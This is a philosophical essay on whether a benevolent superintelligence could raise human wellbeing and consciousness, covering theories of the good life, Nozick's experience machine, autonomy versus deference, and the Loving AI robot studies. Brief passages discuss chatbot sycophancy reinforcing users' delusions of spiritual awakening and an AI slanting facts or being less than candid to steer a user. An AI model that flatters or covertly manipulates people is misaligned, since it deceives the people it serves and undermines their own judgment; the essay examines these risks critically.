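# Could superintelligent AI improve human consciousness and wellbeing? Flourishing, agency and meaning under AI guidance

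## What flourishing, consciousness and AI guidance mean here

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most research on aligning AI with human aims deals with the harm such a system might do. A smaller group of philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers asks whether a safe and benevolent superintelligence could improve people's lives and minds, and what would count as improvement for people who lived by its guidance.

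Suppose a 46-year-old tax lawyer has spent twenty years at one firm. She is good at the work and well paid, but bored, and for some time she has thought about retraining as a mathematics teacher. She asks a superintelligent AI whether to leave. With her permission, the AI has read her diaries and letters. It also has information on how thousands of similar moves turned out, and its goal is for her life to go well. It advises her to leave. She reads its reasons, understands about half of them, and resigns within the month.

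No superintelligent AI exists, and nobody has shown that one would be safe or well disposed towards people. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should build AI that actively supports human flourishing, but concedes that this is unlikely to work unless they can first align AI with plain human intentions.

The assumption is still worth making because it sets aside the easy objection that the lawyer's life could go badly because the AI lied to her. The hard questions arise when the AI is right, and the first is what it is supposed to be right about.

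### Four accounts of a good life

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral value. For example, giving money to a charity may be a good thing to do, but that doesn't settle whether it is good for the giver. Flourishing is a broader term for living well as a whole person, which survey researchers usually divide into health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships.

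Laukkonen and colleagues sort theories of the good life into four families: hedonism, desire satisfaction, objective lists and perfectionism. The encyclopedia counts perfectionism as one way of explaining an objective list, so the number of families depends partly on how the theories are classified, but the difference between perfectionism and objective lists matters in the lawyer's case.

According to hedonism, wellbeing is only the balance of pleasure over pain. The early utilitarian Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. An AI following his principles would forecast the pleasure and pain she would feel over her remaining years in the firm and in the classroom, and recommend the career with the better balance. If teaching would exhaust her and the law leaves her evenings free, the AI could well recommend that she stay at the firm.

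On Bentham's version, only the quantity of pleasure counts, so a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures would, given a long enough life, be better off than a human being with eighty very fulfilling years. Many people would refuse to trade the human life for the oyster's, however long it lasted. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are better in kind, and that the people to trust on this are those who have known both sorts. The lawyer has experienced only one of her two careers and the AI presumably neither, so the AI would have to rely on the testimony of people who have done both jobs, though it could collect a great deal of it.

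Hedonism also gives a well-meaning AI a reason to be less than candid. People tend to get more pleasure when they are absorbed in something they think worthwhile for its own sake than when they pursue pleasure directly. So if the lawyer's pleasure were all that counted, the AI might do best to let her believe that teaching matters in itself, whatever its own calculations showed.

Desire theorists hold instead that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Welfare economists adopted this view because choices are easier to observe than feelings. It is hard to say which desires count. If present desires do, the AI should tell her to resign whenever a bad day makes her want to. The encyclopedia gives the more serious example of a boy who, furious with his mother, holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. Desire theorists therefore consider a person's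 desires over her whole life and give priority to those about its overall shape.

The problem then is that people may know little about the alternatives. A young man who has grown up in a monastery, with no idea what life as a cook or a gardener is like, chooses to remain a monk, and it is far from obvious that this is best for him. The lawyer may understand teaching no better than he understands gardening. The informed version of the theory therefore defines the best life for her as the one she would want if she knew all the facts, leaving questions of value aside.

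No human adviser could supply that much knowledge, but a superintelligence might, so informed desire looks like the theory most favorable to AI guidance. According to the encyclopedia, however, the person must actually have the desire. Giving the lawyer something she doesn't yet want, but would if she knew more, satisfies no desire of hers. The AI therefore has to inform her and wait to see whether she comes to want it, rather than compute her informed preference and act on it.

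An AI that can influence what people want raises a worse difficulty. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a powerful craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. If satisfying more desires always makes a life better, addiction to this drug is an improvement. By that standard, an AI could raise everyone's wellbeing by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy. Ranking desires about one's life as a whole above daily cravings avoids this conclusion about the drug, but it might not avoid the same conclusion about an AI that reshaped those larger desires too.

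Objective list theorists hold that some things, often including knowledge and friendship, are good for a person apart from any pleasure they bring and whether or not she wants them. On this view, the AI would consider what she would learn, what she would accomplish and which friends she would keep. It might tell her to leave the law for teaching even though she would enjoy teaching less. Critics call this élitist. Some list theorists reply that a theory can be both élitist and true. Others adopt a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them.

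If autonomy belongs on the list, then how the lawyer came to leave is part of how well her life is going. An AI that steered her to the right career by bypassing her judgment would have made her life worse in that respect.

Perfectionists hold that such things are good for people because they develop human nature. The idea goes back to Aristotle's account of *eudaimonia*, a Greek word translated as happiness or flourishing. He argued that the good of any being lies in performing its characteristic activity well. For humans that activity is reasoning, so the human good lies in reasoning well, in accordance with the virtues. The usual objection is that this confuses being a fine example of a human being with having a life that goes well for oneself, since we can at least imagine someone who is courageous, just and miserable.

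A perfectionist would have the AI compare how each job would shape the lawyer's character, such as her patience or courage. But deciding whether to leave also exercises her practical wisdom, so a perfectionist could argue for withholding the answer, or for giving it in a form that leaves her some of the reasoning, as a good mathematics teacher does. Under hedonism and the simpler desire theories, only the outcome matters in the end, whereas under perfectionism, or any objective-list theory that includes autonomy, it also matters how she reaches her decision. Most of the disagreement about AI guidance is about how people reach their decisions.

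Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose among the four theories. They describe a virtuous circle in which good character helps people reach worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and then happiness. This is probably often true, but it doesn't help someone choose between a pleasant life in law and a hard but worthwhile one working in a school. An AI that advises that person which to choose has ranked the theories, whether or not its designers admit it.

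No theory of wellbeing settles what the AI may do to promote it. The encyclopedia notes that a person can hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good and without their consent.

### The experience machine

The most famous objection to hedonism comes from *The Experience Machine*, a passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974). Nozick imagined neuropsychologists with a machine that could give you any experience you liked by stimulating your brain. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose the programme beforehand from a large library, and once inside you forget that you chose it. Everyone else may plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out. In a later version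 from 1989, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machine, and you enter for life.

Nozick expected people to decline and gave three reasons why they should. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind nor anything else. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. If he is right, something matters to us besides how life feels from the inside, and hedonism is false, along with every other theory on which only mental states make a life go well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Experience Machine* presents this as an inference to the best explanation, not a strict proof: most people care about living in reality, and the most likely reason is that it is good for them.

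Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher at Duke University, suggested instead that people cling to whatever life they already have. He told participants that they were already living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent preferred to stay when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when it was a millionaire's life in Monaco. The Monaco figure is harder for Nozick to explain, because few people should turn down such a pleasant real life if they value reality for its own sake. However, the prison version had only 24 participants, and Rowland points out that the machine is the status quo in both versions, so attachment to the familiar now favours staying in it. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, has since restated the argument and added risk aversion as another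 cause of people's reluctance.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias. He asked students about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all his best moments. Of the students who read Nozick's original scenario, 16 per cent would have plugged in themselves, while 54.5 per cent of those who read about Boris said that he should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that his fairer scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

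Rowland then rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In the new version, the machine could not malfunction, and Boris had to make an active choice or he would die. This time 73 of 81 participants chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes the study for not offering the option "it makes no difference", which a hedonist would want to choose. Rowland had a partial reply, since he asked participants to explain their choices and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. A second objection in the encyclopedia is harder to answer. When the two lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure, so even someone almost certain that hedonism is true should choose reality in case hedonism is false.

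In the surveys, most people seem to place some value on contact with reality, but many would give it up for enough pleasure. This is a problem for hedonism, but it falls well short of the decisive refutation that philosophers long took Nozick's argument to be.

Unlike someone in the tank, the lawyer has real pupils with real examination results. Two other devices that Nozick imagined are closer to her situation. A transformation machine would turn us into whatever sort of person we wished to be. A result machine would produce any result in the world that we would have produced ourselves, so the novel would exist and the pupils would learn. Neither machine deceives anyone, but Nozick still disliked them because he was disturbed by "their living of our lives for us". Surveys that compare real life with simulated life cannot answer this worry, because it does not depend on illusion.

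### What it could mean to lift consciousness

The hope that AI might "lift" human consciousness covers several ambitions, so people who use the phrase may hope for different things. Whether the AI itself is conscious is a separate question.

The simplest aim is to make experience better or wider, with less pain, more joy, finer perception and perhaps kinds of feeling that nobody has yet had. Better experience need not be more pleasant. Some philosophers accept that only conscious states can make a life go better but deny that pleasantness is what makes them valuable. In 1989, Nozick named understanding nature deeply and being moved by tragedy as worthwhile experiences that are quite unlike a happy mood. An AI would improve the lawyer's consciousness in this sense if it taught her to hear what is going on in a string quartet, or if it cured her insomnia.

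Contemplatives instead seek states in which the sense of being a separate self loosens or disappears. Some people reach these states through long practice in meditation and others through psychedelic drugs. Even people who have experienced them disagree about their value. Nozick remarked that some regard psychoactive drugs as small experience machines, while others regard them as avenues to a deeper reality. For the second group, taking the drug is a way of choosing reality over simulated experience. The same disagreement would arise over an AI that could bring on these states safely and on request. Greater intelligence might not resolve it, since a mystic and a sceptic could agree on every fact about the brain and still differ over what the experience revealed.

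Another kind of growth is in self-understanding and moral awareness, which means seeing one's own motives accurately and noticing whom one's actions affect. In research that Laukkonen and colleagues cite, the signs by which people in different cultures recognise wisdom include self-understanding, concern for others and a readiness to admit uncertainty. This growth can be painful. If the AI shows the lawyer that she wants to leave mainly because a younger colleague won the promotion she had expected, she may understand herself better but feel worse. A person can also feel better without growing in this way, as when somebody spends a blissful month on a retreat and comes back no kinder to her brother.

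### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the capacity to form aims and act effectively on them. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton divide it into capacities that come in degrees: representing one's situation, having goals, estimating what an action will achieve, choosing, planning, and learning from the results. They add autonomy, by which they mean exercising the other capacities more or less without outside control. This undemanding sense suits their aim of covering robot vacuum cleaners and sponge larvae as well as people. Applied to a human life, autonomy usually has the stronger meaning of governing one's life by one's own reasons and values.

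Agency and autonomy can move in opposite directions. Suppose that three years on, the lawyer talks to the AI every evening. She sets herself goals quickly, plans well, and achieves nearly all of them, which she never did at the firm. She has also come to rank things as the AI does, with patience above ambition and friends above money, without ever asking herself whether she agrees. Her agency has grown but her autonomy has shrunk. In Chai and Railton's sense, nothing need be wrong, because nobody controls her or intervenes in what she does. The loss appears only when we ask where her values came from and whether she has ever examined them.

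The reverse also happens. If she had thought it over for a year, ignored the AI and left to build wooden boats, badly and at a loss, she would have accomplished less of what she set out to do, but her life would have been more her own.

### From informing to deciding

"AI guidance" can mean anything from answering a question to managing someone's affairs. Arguments about it become confused when one side means the mild forms and the other means the strong ones. Distinguishing four degrees of guidance helps avoid this.

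An AI that only informs would tell the lawyer what people who left tax law went on to earn, how many went back, and how often she writes in her diary about Sunday-night dread. It would make no recommendation, although its choice of facts could still influence her. An AI that advises, like the one in her case as first described, would also say what it thinks she should do and give reasons she can examine and reject.

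Steering works on her circumstances or her attention. The AI might put teaching courses at the top of her search results, or arrange a lunch with a contented former colleague. Nudges are a mild form of steering. They make one option more likely to be chosen by changing how the options are presented. *Decisional enhancement and autonomy* drew a similar distinction among programmes meant to improve people's decisions, and tested whether the public finds help with conscious deliberation more acceptable than influence that works below awareness. At the far end of the range of guidance, the AI decides for her and sends the letter of resignation itself.

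Any of these kinds of guidance can be consented to or imposed. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. The lawyer could ask the AI to steer her, for instance by hiding job advertisements until she has finished the course, or even authorise it to decide for her. But an AI that appears only to inform her could also impose on her by slanting the facts without her knowledge.

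For ordinary cases, Laukkonen and colleagues offer the model of a doctor or lawyer, whose client benefits from superior knowledge and keeps the final choice. They call this "scaffolded autonomy". It fits advice well, as long as the client really does choose. But suppose the lawyer in our example, who was already taking half of the AI's reasons on trust when she resigned, follows its next hundred recommendations simply because the AI made them. This is deference, which means adopting a judgment because an adviser holds it rather than because one sees the reasons for it. She could refuse at any point, but in practice the AI now decides where she works, whom she sees and what she reads, so there is little practical difference between advising her and deciding for her. Human professionals seldom gain that much influence, if only because their authority is limited to their own field. An AI that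 is wiser than she is about nearly everything has no such limit.

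## The case that superintelligence could widen human experience

Advice about a career leaves the lawyer with the mind she already has. She may end up in a better job, but her insomnia and her low moods go with her. A superintelligence might also offer to change how her mind works. The case for accepting has five steps:

1. What a person can feel, and how she feels on an ordinary day, depends on her brain.
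2. People can change their brains on purpose.
3. A superintelligence could learn to make such changes far more precisely and safely than any doctor can today.
4. Some of the states within its reach would be better than the ones people live in now, including states that hardly anyone has yet had.
5. So people alive today would be better off if it raised their ordinary level of wellbeing and opened those states to them.

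It is hard to dispute that experience depends on the brain, since a general anaesthetic can stop it for an hour. People who believe in an immaterial soul can accept this too, because anaesthetics also work on them. It is also uncontroversial that people deliberately alter their brains with coffee, antidepressants and, more slowly, meditation. What a superintelligence could learn is an empirical question as well, but claims about it are forecasts. Calling some of the resulting states better is a value judgment that brain scans can't settle. The conclusion that a person would be better off raises a further problem, because they might change so much that it is no longer clear who has benefited.

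David Pearce, a British philosopher who has campaigned since the 1990s to abolish suffering, gives the hedonic treadmill as a reason to change the brain rather than only a person's job or society. The hedonic treadmill is people's tendency to drift back to their usual mood after good or bad events. In Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, he claims that no improvement in people's surroundings can permanently reset the brain's default level of wellbeing. The article gives the example of John Stuart Mill, who was depressed in his early twenties when he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he worked for came about, and had to answer no. Pearce's claim is probably too strong, since some circumstances, such as long unemployment, seem to keep people's mood down for years. But if it is roughly right, teaching will cheer the lawyer up only for a while.

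### Four versions of the hope

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is a letter to the reader from a possible future self, who urges three transformations. The first is to secure life against disease and ageing, because seventy years is too short for a mind to mature. The second is to expand people's mental powers, and the third is to raise their wellbeing by removing the roots of suffering from the brain and cultivating pleasure.

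Bostrom's best argument for unknown states is in the part about mental powers. A world without music would be a great loss, but creatures with no ear for music would not notice it. We may likewise be missing other goods without knowing it. Elsewhere, Bostrom writes that the present human way of being is only a minute part of the space of those that physics allows, and that it isn't far-fetched to suppose that some of the rest are extremely valuable. The size of that space proves little, since most of it could be dreadful or blank, but Bostrom needs only a few good regions, and a superintelligence ought to excel at searching for them.

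The letter sounds hedonistic in places. A few grains of pleasure, Bostrom writes, "are worth more than a king's treasure". But his future self also values understanding for its own sake, and has read every library and lived many kinds of human life. Bostrom dismisses meditation, listing it with incantation and acts of parliament among the things that will not get you to Utopia. According to the letter, changing people's physical situation through technology will.

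Pearce's programme has a narrower ethical basis and goes into more biological detail. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview marking thirty years since his manifesto of that name, he describes himself as a negative utilitarian, meaning that he thinks only preventing suffering ultimately matters. He still wants people to be blissful, partly because he counts boredom and disappointment as mild suffering. His central idea is that feelings work as signals and could keep doing so without pain. People would live on "information-sensitive gradients of bliss". They would feel less good when something went wrong, and so would know to attend to it, but even their worst moments would be pleasant.

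Pearce argues that this commits nobody to anyone else's idea of paradise, because people with a higher default mood could keep their values and relationships. That would suit an AI designed to avoid paternalism. But suppose the AI had raised the lawyer's mood before she asked about her job. She wants to leave largely because she is bored. On Pearce's design she would still enjoy tax law less than she would enjoy teaching, so she would have a reason to move, but staying would no longer hurt. Nobody knows whether people act as readily to get from good to better as from bad to good. Pearce proposes to look for pitfalls by studying people such as Jo Cameron, whose mood is naturally very high.

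Pearce expects the change to come mainly through genetics. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes a future in which people edit their own genes with the help of "narrow" AI, software that is good at particular tasks, and reach kinds of consciousness that evolution never made available. The abstract of a 2025 talk on his website, HedWeb, also names AI alongside genome reform as a means of replacing pain. Yet he doubts that digital computers could ever be conscious, and concludes that they could never be fully superintelligent because they could not explore experience from the inside. His vision is the most radical of the four, but it relies least on superintelligent AI as the term is usually understood.

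Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guesses in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could help cure or prevent most mental illness. He then considers treating problems that fall short of illness, such as a quick temper, drowsiness or anxiety. Many people have also had moments of revelation, love or meditative peace, and he thinks such moments could fill a larger share of their lives. He imagines drugs and devices that act on neurons, as well as an AI coach that studies how you deal with people and helps you do it better. Amodei calls the result mental freedom, and doesn't say what people should do with it.

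The computer scientist Ben Goertzel and his co-author Gabriel Axel Montes are closer to the contemplatives. In *The Consciousness Explosion* (Goertzel and Montes, 2024), they expect a technological Singularity, when superintelligent machines advance too fast for ordinary humans to keep working at the forefront. They also call it an "Experiential Singularity" and want people's compassion, ethics and consciousness to develop quickly alongside the machines. They would not be satisfied with a population that became happier but no kinder, although that would achieve much of what Pearce proposes.

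### How much depends on knowledge

Amodei forecasts that AI could fit a hundred years of progress in neuroscience into five or ten. He reasons that a small number of discoveries drive the field, often new tools for measuring the brain or intervening in it precisely, and that AI could produce such tools much faster. He also expects work on artificial neural networks to help, because researchers can experiment on them without brain surgery. He acknowledges that these are guesses and that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. He is less confident about conditions such as psychopathy, where parts of the brain may have developed differently since childhood.

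Pearce wants to end suffering in every species, which he thinks will take at least several centuries. Amodei forecasts something smaller, treatments that people could take if they wanted them. But Pearce's reasons for expecting delay matter for the smaller goal too, because few of them concern a lack of intelligence. Parents would have to agree to edit their children's genes, and that project stalled after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies. Long trials are another obstacle. To learn whether a change of mood is still safe after forty years, somebody has to live with it for forty years, unless a simulation can replace that person. Researchers would have to check the simulation against real lives before they could trust it.

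Pearce's example shows why they would want to check. Scientists gave mice extra copies of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. A person who tried this on herself might add a gene variant that dulls pain, but that variant would have effects of its own, and she would soon need more and more corrections. One could take this as an argument for superintelligence, since no human team could track thousands of such interactions, but it is equally an argument for going slowly, as Bostrom advises in his letter. He writes that all emotions have a function and that people should go easy on engineering paradise until they have the wisdom to do it right.

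A superintelligence could plausibly learn to raise people's mood, but it is much less plausible that it could do so safely for everyone within a decade. Pearce admits that early experimenters would probably suffer accidents and personal tragedies.

### The Loving AI experiments

Changing the brain through conversation is less risky and already possible. Goertzel and the researcher Julia Mossbridge led a project called Loving AI, which used a humanoid robot to guide people towards self-transcendence. They used the term for a state in which people attach less importance to themselves and care more about others.

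*Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot study in Hong Kong in which ten participants each spent ten to fifteen minutes in a private room with Sophia, a Hanson Robotics robot. Sophia talked with them and led exercises in meditation, visualization and relaxation. They answered questionnaires about love, mood and resilience before and after, and a chest strap recorded their heartbeat. On average, they reported more loving feelings, especially towards robots, and a better mood, and their heart rates fell. The researchers call the pilot "an exciting success" but also "preliminary and inconclusive", since it was very small and had no matched controls. "Inconclusive" is fairer, partly because the team was still changing the robot, and only the last three participants met a version that copied their blinks.

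In the most striking session, a fault stopped Sophia from speaking for eight minutes. The robot sat opposite the participant with its eyes closed because its software was copying his. He later said he had had a transcendent experience, and one of the project's leaders suspected it might have been less profound if the robot had worked properly. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether the robot's silent company helped him or whether he would have done as well alone in a quiet room.

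Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues report two larger experiments in *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare*. In September 2017, 26 participants, who may have included the pilot's ten, talked to Sophia for 15 minutes. In June 2018, 35 participants talked for 25 minutes to the robot, to an animated avatar with the same voice, or to the voice alone while facing a blank laptop screen. The software followed rules to choose among prepared phrases and expressions. In the second experiment, a neural network also classified each participant's facial expression as one of seven emotional states, and the robot or avatar then imitated it.

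In both experiments, people reported significantly more love and more "unconditional love" afterwards, but their mood improved significantly only in the first. Heart-rate variability also rose in the first experiment, which Mossbridge and colleagues interpret as a sign of a lighter mental load. In the second, the neural network detected less anger and disgust but more sadness as the conversations went on.

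Curiously, when participants opened their eyes after the second meditation, those whose faces shifted towards sadness and away from happiness tended to report larger gains in love. Changes in the two expressions accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in those gains. These participants may have been deeply moved, or the network, which classified about 63 per cent of its test pictures correctly, may have wrongly labelled relaxed faces as sad.

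Neither experiment included a group that did the exercises without AI or simply rested. A before-and-after design can show that people felt more loving by the end, but not that the AI was the cause. Sitting quietly for 25 minutes might have the same effect, as might answering questions about love twice and guessing what the researchers hope to find. The researchers tried to hide the purpose, but being guided through a meditation by a robot makes much of it obvious.

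People who heard only the voice reported little or no change, which suggests to Mossbridge and colleagues that the technology caused the effect in the other groups and that participants weren't just giving the expected answers. This is weak evidence. The team does not report assigning people to the groups at random or testing the difference between the groups directly, and the 35 participants were split into three groups of only about a dozen each. A famous robot may also raise higher expectations than a blank screen, and several members of the team worked for the company that makes the robot.

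A better trial would randomly assign people to an AI guide, a human teacher, a recording of the same words, or a quiet room. Some months later, researchers would ask the people who live with the participants whether anything had changed. Even then, we would learn little about the upper limit of AI guidance, because Sophia was scripted and a superintelligence would be nothing like it. The experiments do suggest that people can take part in a contemplative exercise guided by a clumsy machine. Three participants allowed the researchers to publish videos of their whole sessions, and all three reported more love afterwards, although Sophia or its avatar made obvious errors each time.

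### Intelligence and love

The Loving AI questionnaires measured feelings of love, including love for robots and other inanimate objects. The researchers did not measure whether anyone treated a spouse or a stranger better the following week, which would be the important question for the theologian Ted Peters.

Peters argues in *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* (2022) that intelligence has no built-in moral direction, so a far more intelligent being would remain morally ambiguous. His list of the marks of intelligence runs from a membrane between inside and outside to sound judgment, but does not include compassion. He thinks transhumanists who treat greater intelligence as the goal of spiritual life confuse "the penultimate with the ultimate". For him, the ultimate end is love, which he explains through compassion and the common good.

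This objection fails against the assumption of a benevolent superintelligence, because good will is already part of that assumption. It has more force against the hope for human minds. Widening the lawyer's perception and doubling her memory would give her more power to do whatever she already wanted, which might include getting even with the colleague who was promoted instead of her.

Defenders reply that compassion depends on the brain just as mood does, so a superintelligence could strengthen it too. Goertzel and Montes call for this kind of growth, and Pearce discusses empathogens, drugs such as MDMA that make people feel warm towards one another for a few hours. He thinks the greatest danger is leaving human nature as it is, with its readiness for violence.

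But a drug or a gene that makes someone feel loving may not make her love anyone well. On Peters's account, love involves giving things up for other people, often when one doesn't feel like it. A friend who listens to your complaints while bored and tired arguably shows more love than one who feels loving because of MDMA. A defender of such enhancements can answer that a warmer temperament makes these sacrifices easier and more frequent, and that we don't think less of people who were born kind. I think this answer is right about conduct.

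It leaves open whether the person's kindness is her own achievement, which matters to a perfectionist but hardly at all to the people she helps.

The two sides differ more deeply on suffering. One passage that Peters quotes describes it as "a door through which God can enter". Pearce wants to end suffering permanently, at least when it is involuntary, and he believes that religious people can join him. He points out that no scripture forbids editing one's genes and that painless surgery no longer scandalizes anybody. Peters is not wholly opposed to enhancement. He recommends that Christians board the transhumanist train and get off when it approaches danger. Better neuroscience would not determine where the danger begins, because that is a question of value.

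### Awakening and delusion

Bostrom's future self reminds the reader of moments that felt "so real, on a whole different level of real". Mystics describe their experiences in similar terms, as do some people during psychosis, so feeling that one has seen the truth is not evidence that one has.

In 2025 and 2026, clinicians described chatbot users who came to believe, through their conversations, that they had spiritually awakened. Such reports can show that this happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and stayed well. A single case also rarely shows whether the chatbot started the belief or kept agreeing with someone who was already falling ill. One likely contributor is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

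The reports raise a concern about Loving AI. Most participants in the pilot said that Sophia had no ulterior motives and was not judging them, and the researchers thought this acceptance was part of what made the exercises work. It may do no harm to someone who is relaxed and well, but a companion that accepts whatever a person says is dangerous for someone who has just concluded that she is a prophet.

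Defenders can fairly say that sycophancy is a defect of present chatbots, and that an honest superintelligence would notice signs of illness earlier than a friend would. Pearce also discourages people from exploring psychedelic states until science has learned to control the brain's reward system. Both points are good, but even an honest AI has to decide what to say about an experience that isn't a symptom. Suppose the lawyer comes out of a long meditation, sleeping and working normally, and says she now knows she was never separate from her dead father. If the AI tells her that she discovered something, or that she didn't, it sides with either the mystic or the sceptic. It would do better to leave that question to her and watch whether she can still doubt the idea.

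### Who benefits from a changed mind

Even a good change that involves no delusion might not be good for the person who agrees to it. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019) discusses utilitronium, matter rearranged to produce nothing but intense, uniform bliss. Most people don't want to become utilitronium, and Pearce suggests that this is partly because the bliss "wouldn't be me". Resetting a person's mood, by contrast, seems to preserve most of her values, memories and preferences.

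That is convincing for a modest rise in mood. People recover from long depressions, and their families usually say that they are themselves again. But Pearce admits in the 2025 interview that the modest version is the "homely story" he tells a conservative audience. When Joy asks whether human minds have a place in the future, he says no, and that "archaic humans" should be "reprogrammed or retired". If the lawyer's successor thinks in ways she could not follow and cares about nothing she cares about, a happy being has replaced an unhappy one. The world may be better for it, but it is hard to see what she has gained. Montes and Goertzel's *Mindplexes, Non-Ordinary Consciousness, and Artificial General Intelligence* describes a "global brain" as a likely prospect. If joining it meant that her mind no longer had clear boundaries, it would be even harder to see what she had gained.

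Bostrom replies that the change can be as gradual as the one that turned a baby into the adult reading his letter. The analogy has force because almost nothing in a baby's mind survives into middle age, yet we believe that growing up is good for the baby and would pity someone who never did. A critic can answer that the lawyer, unlike a baby, has friendships, half-finished plans and a view of what matters, and that losing them would harm her in a way that growing up does not harm a baby. Parfit thought we should worry about how much of a person's memory, intention and character continues, rather than about identity. On his view, there need be no moment at which the lawyer ceases to exist, but her reason to want the change weakens as less of her survives it.

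It is also unclear who could judge the result. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) opens with the philosopher George Berkeley's remark that if we knew for one hour what it was to be an angel, we would return to this world with loathing, even to its brightest throne. This is Mill's test again, but his judges, who had known both sorts of pleasure, kept the same mind while they compared them, whereas here the experience would change the judge's mind. Someone whose mood has been greatly raised will probably approve of the change, and might approve just as warmly if the AI had made a mistake. The lawyer can't imagine the state well enough beforehand to want it for what it is, so she would have to take the AI's word that it is good.

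Small, reversible steps would help. She could accept a slight change and live with it for a year, while she still clearly remembered how things used to feel. Then the AI could restore her old mood for a month and ask her to choose. She would still be choosing in one mood or the other, and might choose differently in each, so she and the AI would need to agree before the first step on which choice counts.

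## The case for taking advice from a wiser machine

The lawyer could also keep the mind she has and do what the AI recommends. People already take an expert's word on serious matters. Patients swallow tablets whose chemistry they couldn't explain, and clients sign contracts on a solicitor's advice. The argument for treating a superintelligence the same way is that people often misjudge what is good for themselves and for others, and a superintelligence would do so less often. If it makes sense to follow a doctor's advice about your kidneys because she errs less than you do, it makes sense to follow a superintelligence's advice about how to live.

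Almost everyone accepts that people misjudge. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, name ignorance, confusion and bias among the sources of moral error that AI might help to correct. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, note that people often fail even by their own standards. Someone who cares about recycling puts her cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. In the 1990s, plague outbreaks in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, but nobody enforced such measures against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which did more harm. Racist intuitions can distort the judgments of people who sincerely believe in equality. You can accept these examples without a theory of which morality is true.

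A superintelligence would, almost by definition, make fewer errors about facts, such as what the cup is made of. The claim that it would also make fewer errors about values needs more support. An astronomer can prove her competence by predicting an eclipse, but no such event would prove that an adviser had been right to rank patience above ambition. The comparison with doctors is also weaker than it looks, because patient and doctor usually both want the patient to recover, whereas the lawyer is partly asking what she should want. Two well-known proposals try to avoid this problem by having the machine start from people's own values.

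### The ideal observer and the artificial moral advisor

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that moral statements are about the reactions of an ideal observer. On one common reading, calling an act right means that such an observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture and use them all at once. It has no stake in the matter, is not swayed by emotion, and judges consistently. It is otherwise a normal person. Firth gave it all the facts, not only the morally relevant ones, because he could not have picked out the relevant ones without already knowing what morality is.

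Critics objected that no human being could fit this description. The Oxford philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu reply that software might come close enough to be useful. The user of their artificial moral advisor first supplies moral criteria, meaning the values, goals and principles she wants to act on. If she can't state them, the software asks what she thinks is right in various situations and works out rules from her answers. She could also choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic or utilitarian experts had programmed.

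The software then gathers the facts relevant to those criteria and assesses how well each option meets them. For a strict utilitarian, it would calculate only the expected benefit of each option, while for other people it would give that benefit whatever weight their values assign it. It then returns the best option, perhaps with the others ranked below it. Someone who cares about animals and asks where to eat might get the name of a nearby restaurant that buys no meat from intensive farms.

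Every recommendation is therefore conditional, such as "if these are your principles, you ought to go to this restaurant." Unlike Firth's observer, who gives everybody the same verdict, this adviser gives a conservative and a socialist different ones. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that much relativism because they want to respect people's autonomy. To limit the relativism, they would have a panel of experts add moral filters that stop the software from, for example, advising anyone to kill or steal. They admit that killing or stealing is occasionally right and that the software would be useless in those cases.

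An adviser of this kind would do the part of moral thinking that people find hardest. In *Why I Co-Authored a Book with ChatGPT*, Metzl (2026) recalls asking GPT-5 for the ten rules most likely to bring love, peace and justice if everyone followed them. The list included treating every being with compassion, speaking truthfully and sharing generously. He found it profound and argues that AI could help people live more morally. But few people need a machine to tell them to be truthful and compassionate. They need help deciding what to do when the truth would hurt someone, which an unranked list of rules doesn't provide.

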